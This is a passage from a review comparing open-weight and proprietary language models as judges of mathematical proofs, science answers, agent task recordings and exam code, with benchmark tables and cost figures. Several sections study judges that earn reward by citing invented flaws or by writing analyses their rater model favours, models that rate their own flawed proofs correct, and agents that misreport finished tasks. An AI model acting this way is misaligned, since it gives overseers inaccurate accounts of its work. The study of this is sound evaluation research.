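The claim that the best open judges are no worse than Opus rests on a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a deficit larger than a chosen margin. Grayzel set the margin at 5 points, or 10 proofs out of 200, and resampled the proofs to estimate the uncertainty. gpt-oss-120b led Opus by 2.0 points (90% interval −2.0 to +6.0), and DeepSeek led by 0.5 (−3.5 to +4.5). Both intervals were entirely above −5, so both judges passed. Gemma trailed Opus by 6.0 points and failed.

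A judge that passes the test is unlikely to be more than 5 points worse than Opus, but it isn't necessarily as good. The 5-point margin is fairly generous here. Of the 200 proofs, 143 failed, so a program that rejects every proof scores 71.5%, and Opus beats it by only 14 points. A judge could lose more than a third of that advantage and still pass.

The large share of failing proofs also helps DeepSeek, which tends to reject proofs. It rejected 12 of the 57 passing proofs, while Opus rejected 4. On balanced accuracy, the measure used in the April study, DeepSeek is almost 4 points behind Opus instead of slightly ahead. Which model comes out ahead therefore depends on the measure, but the difference comes from only a few proofs, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek is worse.

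gpt-oss-120b leads on both measures, but this was the best of its four runs. Its average agreement was 85.1%, while DeepSeek's was 88.1%. With these averages, both still pass the test against Opus, and they also pass when whole problems are resampled instead of single proofs. Grayzel ran the proprietary judges only once, so nobody knows how much their scores would move.

The price difference is much more certain. gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. At its default reasoning setting, Gemini cost about 22 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, and raising the setting to high quadrupled Gemini's cost without improving agreement. Reducing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to save money would be a mistake, because on a separate sample its agreement was 84% at the highest setting and 72% at the lowest. The prices are from May 2026, and those for open models depend on the company hosting them.

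The proprietary judges did better at ranking proofs by quality. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.70 to 0.72 between the proprietary judges' scores and the human grades, and 0.62 to 0.68 for the three open judges. Ranking matters when a judge has to award partial credit or tell a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one. The lead may not be real, though, because the open judges reached 0.70 to 0.74 on the full benchmark, and Grayzel could not afford to run the proprietary judges on all of it.

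### Unanimous and majority verdicts

Grayzel compared the three open judges, on all 1,000 proofs, with two ways of combining them. A proof passes under the majority rule if at least two judges accept it, and under the unanimous rule if all three do. The columns for rejected proofs and balanced accuracy are again calculated from the published figures.

| Judge or rule | Agreement | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
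|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.2% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 95.3% | 72.2% | 64.0% | 83.8% |
| Majority | 86.3% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| Unanimous | 87.9% | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.5% | 85.4% |

The unanimous rule has the highest agreement, partly because a large share of the proofs fail, but the majority rule has the highest balanced accuracy. A majority can outvote a judge that detected an error, as with the step labels in Hard2Verify. DeepSeek alone rejected 90.4% of the failing proofs, but the majority rejected only 83.8%.

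Grayzel noticed the strength of the unanimous rule while analysing the data, then predicted that it would score highest on 600 proofs held out from all earlier exploration. It scored 87.3%, the same as the majority rule and slightly below DeepSeek alone. It kept its advantage in precision on these proofs, at 86.1% against 77.6%, and also on ProofBench. On ProofBench, however, it rejected 41.5% of the passing proofs, and the ranking of the individual judges by kappa reversed, with Gemma first and DeepSeek last.

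The unanimous rule also gave steadier results. Over four runs on the 200-proof sample, its agreement had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with more than 2 for gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek alone. A single model can provide much of the benefit. Passing a proof only when three runs of gpt-oss-120b all accepted it raised that model's agreement to 88.8%, at a cost of about a dollar per 200 proofs.

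The MathArena project, which tests models on new competitions, is similarly cautious with proprietary judges. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each grade a proof. If their marks are within one point of each other, the lowest one counts, because judges tend to be too generous. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the team still reviewed every solution by hand and found that small problems in the wording of the marking schemes had often misled the judges.

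Even the unanimous rule passed 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, about one in seven of those it accepted. Of these, 32 were close calls that the humans had given a 4 or a 5. The judges were not allowed to use those marks, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for a mostly sound proof with a gap. When GPT-5.5 graded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the humans on 22 and with the judges on 18.

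### Whether the reference closed the gap

Grayzel suggests that having a reference leaves the judge with less to do. This would fit *No Free Labels*, where a human-written key let weak judges catch up with strong ones on short answers. Both studies also included gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes them easier to compare. Gemini was ahead in the study without a reference, and gpt-oss-120b at least matched it in the study with one. But the reference was only one of several differences between the studies.

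| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | no | yes |
| Marks that count as correct | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Proofs in the open-proprietary comparison | three datasets | 200 from IMO-GradingBench |
| Proprietary judges | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Open judges | two gpt-oss and two Qwen3.5 models | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B |
| Open judges' reasoning | high only in a side test | strongest or default setting |
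| Prompts | three, from lenient to very strict | one |
| Main measure | balanced accuracy | agreement |

Several of these changes could narrow the gap even without a reference solution. Higher reasoning settings improved gpt-oss-120b in both studies. A lower pass mark means that a proof with one small slip no longer counts as flawed. This probably favours the open judges, since their main fault is accepting flawed proofs. The August study did not include GPT-5.2, which accepted the fewest flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench in April.

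Experiments that gave the same judges the same proofs with and without a reference provide better evidence, and their results are less encouraging. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with eight judges on the Open Proof Corpus. The reference changed the judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With the reference, the open Qwen3-235B's gap to GPT-5 shrank from 7.5 points to 4.1, but DeepSeek-R1 stayed about 8 points behind.

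Ma and colleagues also separated the reference solution from the marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on each problem. The table gives each judge's average error on ProofBench, in points on a 0–7 scale.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (proprietary) | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
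| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The reference helped GPT-5 more than DeepSeek-R1, so the difference between them grew from 1.1 points to 1.3. The marking scheme reduced it to 0.3. A reference shows one way to prove the result, but the judge still has to decide whether a different argument is valid and how serious a gap is. A marking scheme settles some of those decisions in advance. But part of its benefit may come from the design of the test, because the human graders had used the same schemes. With newly generated schemes, o3's grades moved further from the human grades.

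Grayzel withheld the marking schemes, so the open judges in that study must have caught up for some other reason. They are newer than DeepSeek-R1 and may use a reference better. They may also have relied on it less, given enough reasoning. Running all three on the same 200 proofs without the reference would help settle this, and would cost under two dollars in total at these prices. The proprietary judges would have to be tested the same way to show whether the gap between open and proprietary judges changes.

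A reference doesn't make a strong judge reliable on the hardest problems either. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five runs fixed this. Outside competitions, a reference often doesn't exist. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) presents a grading method that needs both a reference and a marking scheme, and notes that neither would normally exist for peer review of new theorems.

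## AdvancedMathBench: judges on university-level proofs

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested judges on university mathematics instead of competition problems. The judging part of their benchmark, AdvancedMathBench, contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a university contest. Open-weight judges did about as well as proprietary ones, even though open-weight models were much worse at writing such proofs.

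### What the experts recorded

Experts with doctoral-level training read every proof and classified its errors as fatal, which break the argument, or recoverable, which need only a local fix (a notation mistake, for example). They recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and an explanation.

One of the proofs is an attempt to show that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The argument is that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but the proof doesn't establish that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest. The experts marked this gap, in step 9, as fatal. They also marked a recoverable error in step 5, where the proof mixes two sign conventions.

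The judge reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and lists any errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then compares the judge's list with the experts' notes. A correct acceptance earns 1 point and a wrong verdict earns nothing. A correct rejection earns:

- 1 point if the judge found every error that the experts recorded and raised no significant false objection
- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed a recoverable one or added a minor false objection
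- 0.5 if it missed the fatal error and rejected the proof for other reasons

gpt-oss-120b is itself one of the weakest judges in the test, but comparing two lists of errors is much easier than checking a proof. Its grades agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

### Open and proprietary judges level

The table gives the results without and with the check on reasons. The first column of scores shows how often each model's own proofs of undergraduate problems were correct.

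| Judge | Weights | Own proofs correct | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | proprietary | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | proprietary | 53.3% | 78.4% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 63.6% |
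| GLM-5.2 | open | 44.5% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 48.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 40.0% | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 53.0% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% | 47.9% |
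| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | open | 27.0% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% | 46.4% |

When the judges' reasons are checked, the proprietary judges average 58.5% and the open ones 57.2%. GPT-5.5 is included at two settings, and counting only the higher one lowers the proprietary average to 57.2% as well. Proprietary models lead by much more at writing proofs, with 55.3% against 39.0% on undergraduate problems and 35.9% against 23.6% on qualifying-exam problems.

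DeepSeek's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is well within sampling error. The published error counts imply that the benchmark has roughly 400 flawed proofs, so a different sample could easily move a rejection rate by four points. gpt-oss-120b did far worse on AdvancedMathBench than on Hard2Verify or in the August grading study, where it had a reference solution.

gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B have identical verdict scores. Each score averages four responses per proof, so a match to the decimal on both rates would be quite a coincidence, and one row may be a copying mistake. If so, gpt-oss-120b's row is the more likely culprit. Its acceptance rate for correct proofs rises from 95.2% to 95.3% when reasons count, although the check should only be able to remove credit. Intern's row, by contrast, roughly fits the separately published counts of its errors. The scores with reasons checked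 differ between the two models, and they are safer to use.

Kong and colleagues had Intern judge each candidate proof several times and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied. This makes the benchmark harder to judge than a typical set of proofs, and it probably lowers the scores of Intern and any judge with similar weaknesses. The experts could also consult model-written assessments of each proof. They were told not to trust these assessments, which could still have drawn their attention to some errors and away from others.

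A proof counts as flawed if it has even one recoverable error, so a judge that accepts a proof whose only error is a slip of notation has made a false acceptance. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 had only a citation of the wrong earlier step or lemma, while 51 had an unjustified logical leap. This strict rule may penalize lenient judges such as Claude Opus 4.8 more, but the paper doesn't report how many proofs had only recoverable errors.

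GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, rejecting 95 correct proofs. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example faulting a proof for leaving out routine steps, as mathematicians normally do.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Checking the judges' reasons lowers Balanced F1 by 9.0 points on average. Almost all of the drop comes from flawed proofs, where the average score falls from 57.5% to 45.2%. A correct rejection earned about 0.79 of a point on average (45.2 / 57.5).

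The judges could have produced that average by nearly always finding the fatal error and missing only minor ones, or by missing the fatal error in as many as 43% of their correct rejections and analysing the rest perfectly. So the drop shows that judges often give incomplete or mistaken reasons, but not how often they reject a flawed proof for entirely the wrong reason. Even the adjusted scores give credit for bad reasoning, since a judge that rejected every flawed proof for invented reasons would score 50% on those proofs.

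Anyone using the judge's comments to repair a proof needs the judge to identify the actual error as well as reach the right verdict. If a judge objected only to the sign convention in the circle proof, the proof would still be invalid after someone fixed the convention.

### Whether better provers are better judges

Kong and colleagues conclude that skill at writing proofs does not reliably predict skill at judging them. The rank correlation between writing and overall judging was only 0.21 on 31 qualifying-exam problems, with 91 proofs to judge. Models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the correct ones (−0.49), and the two effects largely cancelled out.

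The full results give more support to the idea that better solvers judge better. Across all 11 rows of the table, the rank correlation between undergraduate proof-writing and Balanced F1 with reasons checked is 0.60. But the two weakest provers are also the two weakest judges, and without them the correlation is only 0.28. A model apparently needs some ability to write proofs before it can judge them well, but above that level, how readily it objects to a proof also matters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the two best provers in the table, yet one is too strict and the other far too lenient.

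Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested the link more directly by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. On their proof-checking test, the share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. The training rewarded only final answers, so practice at writing proofs might have helped more.

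### Training a judge on the experts' reasons

The strongest judge in the paper is the version of Intern that Kong and colleagues retrained.

The roughly 2,000 expert annotations came mostly from flawed proofs, and a judge trained on these annotations alone learned to reject too many proofs. AdvancedMathBench balanced the data by having models repair the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 and became examples of correct work.

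The training used GRPO, with gpt-oss-120b awarding the same points as in the benchmark. The next table illustrates the effect with four invented judgements of the circle proof.

| Judgement | Reward for verdict only | Advantage | Reward with reasons | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects, citing steps 9 and 5 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.18 |
| Rejects, citing step 9 only | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +0.51 |
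| Rejects, citing only a sound step | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Accepts | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.52 |

Rewarding only the verdict reinforces all three rejections equally, which is the weakness of RM-R1's training. If the reward also covers the reasons, training makes the rejection based on a sound step slightly less likely. But if every other judgement in the group had accepted the proof, that rejection would still have the highest reward, and training would reinforce it.

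The researchers then tested each addition to the recipe on 94 held-out proofs, counting only verdicts.

| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern, before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Trained with a reward for reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| … plus more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
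| … plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| … plus the rule that all eight runs must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9% |

The repaired proofs added the most, at 12.7 points. Rewarding reasons added 2.6 points over rewarding verdicts alone, a difference too small to be sure of with 94 proofs. The eight-run rule added 3.0 points, so repetition explains only a small part of the lead over GPT-5.5.

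The rule also rejected few additional correct proofs. The trained judge accepted 81.4% of correct proofs in one run and 79.4% in all eight. If the runs had been independent, it would have accepted only 19% in all eight, so it must have given nearly the same verdicts on correct proofs every time. Stricter procedures don't always work this well. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a grading pipeline for research-level mathematics reduced false acceptances of written proofs but increased false rejections, and overall agreement did not improve.

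The trained judge's 11.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 may be partly due to its prompt, which included a reference solution when GPT-5.5's apparently did not. On the Open Proof Corpus, a reference solution changed accuracy by less than five points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The judge's training data also included many other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the test shows that it can handle new proofs, but not necessarily new problems. Its score is not comparable with the 65.1% that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored on the whole benchmark, because the 82.1% was measured on different proofs and without considering the judge's reasons.

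This judge also produced the proof-writing scores in the main table. Its errors tend to shrink the score differences between models, so the real gap between open and proprietary provers may be wider than 16 points.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's judge

Eight months earlier, Shao and colleagues had rewarded judges for giving sound reasons when they trained the open-weight DeepSeekMath-V2. At first the judge's reward depended on its output format and on how close its score (0, 0.5 or 1) was to the experts' score. They saw that a judge could give a flawed proof the right score, cite a made-up flaw, and still earn full reward.

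To prevent this, they had mathematicians rate the judge's written analyses and trained a second model to predict those ratings. The reward became a product:

reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the analysis

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score justified by invented flaws in the proof can earn nothing, while the AdvancedMathBench rule would give it 0.5. The second model also doesn't need expert notes on a proof, so it can check analyses of proofs that no person has read.

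The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores did not become more accurate. The same kind of model supplied the reward and measured the rise in quality, so the judge may partly have learned to write analyses that this kind of model rates highly. These results and the small gain in the AdvancedMathBench ablation suggest that rewarding a judge's reasons makes its explanations more useful but may do little for its verdicts.

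Shao and colleagues also used the two models to replace human labels. The judge analysed each new proof many times, and the second model checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the second model confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

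The same model learned to write proofs and assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Training therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A proof that scores zero still earns a reward of 0.24 if the self-assessment also rates it zero and gives a sound analysis, but earns nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect.

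The evidence that this judge works is mostly indirect. Experts confirmed that the competition problems the system fully solved were those whose proofs had passed all 64 checks. That is encouraging for the system's own proofs, but it doesn't show how well the judge handles other models' errors.

### Newer judges

As of early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published proof-judging scores. The newest proprietary models with published scores are those Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested in October. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole proofs from two benchmarks.

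| Judge | Weights | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | proprietary | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | proprietary | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | proprietary | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | open | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on human labels | open | 63.1% | 57.0% |

The proprietary models outperform the open judges by a wide margin, but the open judges have only 4 billion parameters. The test doesn't include large open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it doesn't show whether they judge proofs as well as the proprietary models do.

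The two small judges show that training labels need not come from people. For the LeanPRM labels, a Claude model wrote each step of a proof both in ordinary language and as code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Where Lean rejected a step, a second model decided whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the code. The researchers kept the proofs with mathematical errors and labelled the failing step and everything after it as wrong. The labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled as mathematical errors and considered 26 sound. Even so, the judge trained on the LeanPRM labels did better than the one trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks, perhaps partly because the human labels came from short solutions instead of proofs.

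Two other recent comparisons had different results. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tested judges on 48 olympiad proofs with planted errors. It used a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily to measure agreement. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the open DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64 and the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro 0.45, but two other open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5, scored only 0.30 and 0.28. Human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model exceeded 0.53.

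*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on 90 proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.77 with the human marks. A single run of the small open model Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B reached only 0.56, but averaging repeated runs improved this greatly.

The available evidence for the GPT-6 generation is limited to individual cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve independent checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, a refereeing system running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the proof and suggested fixes. The published cases are OSVerify's successes, so they don't give an error rate for any of these models,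 but this one shows that a dozen checks by some of the strongest models can all miss a real error in a research proof.

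## Judges outside mathematical proof: science answers, exams and computer tasks

Outside proof-checking, a judge often has more information, such as a reference answer, a marking scheme or a recording of what an AI agent did. The best open-weight judges still come within a few points of the best proprietary ones on average. In tests on two university exams, however, judges with equal average scores reacted very differently to a few extra sentences in the prompt.

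### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) tested judges on 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. The judges were given the correct final answer but also had to check the reasoning. Eighteen experts labelled the solutions and passed only those with a correct answer and sound reasoning.

The table gives accuracy on the final answers alone and on whole solutions.

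| Judge | Weights | Final answers | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | proprietary | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | open | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | proprietary | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 87.8% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 88.1% | 77.0% |
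| Qwen3-4B | open | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to compare answers | open | 88.7% | 73.3% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning scored 5.4 points higher than gpt-oss-120b and only 1.5 points lower than Gemini, although they call gpt-oss-120b the best open judge. The selection of solutions put gpt-oss-120b at a disadvantage, because the researchers had it judge every candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied.

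Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by 9.9 points on whole solutions but only 3.6 on final answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 9.0 and 3.8. Extended reasoning therefore seems to help mostly with checking a derivation.

The overall scores make the judges look better at checking reasoning than they are. In an expert-annotated sample, 17% of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation. If PRIME has a similar share, a judge that compared final answers perfectly and never read the reasoning would score about 83%, more than gpt-oss-120b scored. On the solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, gpt-oss-120b caught 45.9% of the flaws, Qwen3-4B 22.1% and CompassVerifier 4.7%. The paper gives no such figures for proprietary judges. The general-purpose models were instructed to presume that the working was correct unless they found a definite error, which may have made them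 more lenient. CompassVerifier did not receive this prompt.

Even a judge that misses half of these flaws can improve training. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to reward two Qwen3 models, either for every correct answer or only for correct answers with sound reasoning. Requiring sound reasoning raised the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7%, and the 14B model's from 43.2% to 47.1%. But on one of the seven, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, the 14B model's score fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

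### Comparing final answers

*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on the narrower task of deciding whether a response's final answer matches the reference. Its benchmark has 2,500 responses, divided equally among mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. In 30% of them, the answer comes from rewriting the reference in another form, for example by factoring a formula. At least two human experts labelled each response, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts agreed.

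GPT-5 scored 84.9% and gpt-oss-120b scored 81.2%. Models built for extended reasoning had no clear advantage. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B scored 78.2%, while its reasoning version scored 77.0% and wrote two and a half times as much. Both could reason briefly before the verdict, which helped in other experiments in the paper. The lack of further gain from extended reasoning is consistent with the *PRIME* results, where it did little to help models check final answers.

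The researchers also trained their own judge from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it first on short explanations by larger models, then with reinforcement learning that penalized long outputs. It scored 86.3%, slightly ahead of GPT-5. On two benchmarks by other teams, it scored 93.0% and 90.3%, compared with GPT-5's 91.8% and 90.4%.

Part of the trained judge's lead on the main benchmark probably comes from practice with rewritten answers, since the same process produced its training data and the test data. GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. In chemistry, the trained judge scored 80.6%, against 88.0% for GPT-5.

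### Whether an agent finished the job

AI agents can operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands, and a judge may have to decide whether they completed a task. In July 2026, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues) compared 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of agents' attempts. The agents worked on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers, sometimes for 100 steps. Each judge read the instruction, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the last five screenshots.

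Three annotators labelled each recording independently. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings, and two senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. An agent that gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer was counted as failing, much as *PRIME* treats right answers with flawed reasoning.

Pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of labels. The paper also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, but the ordinary alpha can't be higher than about 0.67 (1 − 16.7/50), because the annotators disagreed on 16.7% of the yes-or-no labels and chance alone would make them disagree on at most 50%. The task was evidently harder for people than a reader would infer from the 0.80. The senior review should have made the final labels more reliable than those from the first round.

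The table includes OS-Shepherd-9B, a judge the researchers trained from Qwen3.5-9B. The last column covers a hard subset of 284 recordings, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | Weights | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
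| OS-Shepherd-9B | open | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 50.1% |

The 17 proprietary judges average 86.1%, and the ten open judges in the main comparison average 79.9%. A model's age seems to matter at least as much as its size, although Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to small open models. Leaving out the five open models with 35 billion parameters or fewer narrows the gap from 6.2 points to 4.6. Leaving out the three models of the older Qwen3-VL series, one of which has 235 billion parameters, narrows it to 3.4. On the hard subset, the open Qwen3.5-397B matched GPT-5.5 in balanced accuracy, but it did so by accepting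 nearly all the successes and more than half of the failures.

As with proofs, most judges were too lenient. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one, and the most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task. Judges relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while showing different screenshots changed it by less than half a point. In one failed attempt, an agent presented a documentary as recently popular even though the screen showed that it dated from 2017.

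Training corrected much of this leniency. The researchers had several strong judges assess tens of thousands of other recordings and kept those on which nearly all agreed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the judges' verdicts and explanations, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 recordings, mostly failures that looked like successes. The trained model rejected 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, but accepted 86.6% of successes, down from 98.9%. Its overall accuracy equals the average for proprietary judges. Running it on the whole benchmark costs an estimated $1.36, compared with $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the hard subset, it remains well behind the best proprietary judges.

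Combining judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. The top judges agreed at a kappa of about 0.71, and a majority vote of the best three gained only about a point over the best one. Running the same judge again with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts but barely affected its accuracy. These changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark score, but they add noise in training, where each verdict is the reward for a particular attempt.

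### How the prompt changes a judge

*PRIME* and *OSReward* each report one score per judge, obtained with one basic prompt, so their results don't show how much the wording matters. Zheng and colleagues tried a second prompt in the *SCI-Verifier* tests. The ordinary Qwen3-30B scored 88.7% on one of the outside benchmarks with the first prompt, less than two points behind GPT-5, but 75.4% with the second. The same change raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 7.8 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 6.4 on another. The trained 8B judge's score changed by less than a point on both. The researchers didn't try the second prompt on any proprietary judge, but in the proof-grading tests by Naik and colleagues, a very strict prompt badly hurt GPT-5.2's performance.

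*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied wording in much more detail. Its main test, from September 2026, uses a computer vision exam that 570 students took. Two people had independently marked each student's code out of 35. The judge received the questions, marking scheme, reference solution and student's code, but not the code's output. The researchers tried 171 configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and settings). They measured each configuration's error as the average distance between its marks and the average of the two human marks.

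The two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 1.64 points against the average of their marks. This comparison favours Gemini, because the average is less noisy than either grader's mark, but Gemini also did better than a human grader in a test that corrects for this. The 17 open-weight models had errors of 2.85 to 7.49.

The researchers then replaced the prompt's opening line, which describes the judge as strict but fair, with a three-sentence "strict grader" preamble. The preamble describes the judge as a harsh teaching assistant and instructs it to give the lowest defensible mark to work that is incomplete or buggy or that departs from the marking scheme. It ends with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

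With this preamble, the errors of 14 of the 17 open models, including at least one from each of the six developers, rose above 8 points, the highest error that Habibullah and colleagues treat as acceptable. This limit is about three times the difference between the human graders. It is generous because a judge can be 7 marks out of 35 away from the human average for a typical student and still count as acceptable. For comparison, giving every student zero produces an error of about 26 points.

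The table gives errors on this exam and on a second one, which is marked out of about 65. Lower is better.

| Judge | Weights | First exam, ordinary | First exam, strict | Second exam, ordinary | Second exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | proprietary | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
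| Claude Opus 5 | proprietary | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| GLM-4-32B | open | 2.85 | 9.66 | 8.03 | 12.18 |
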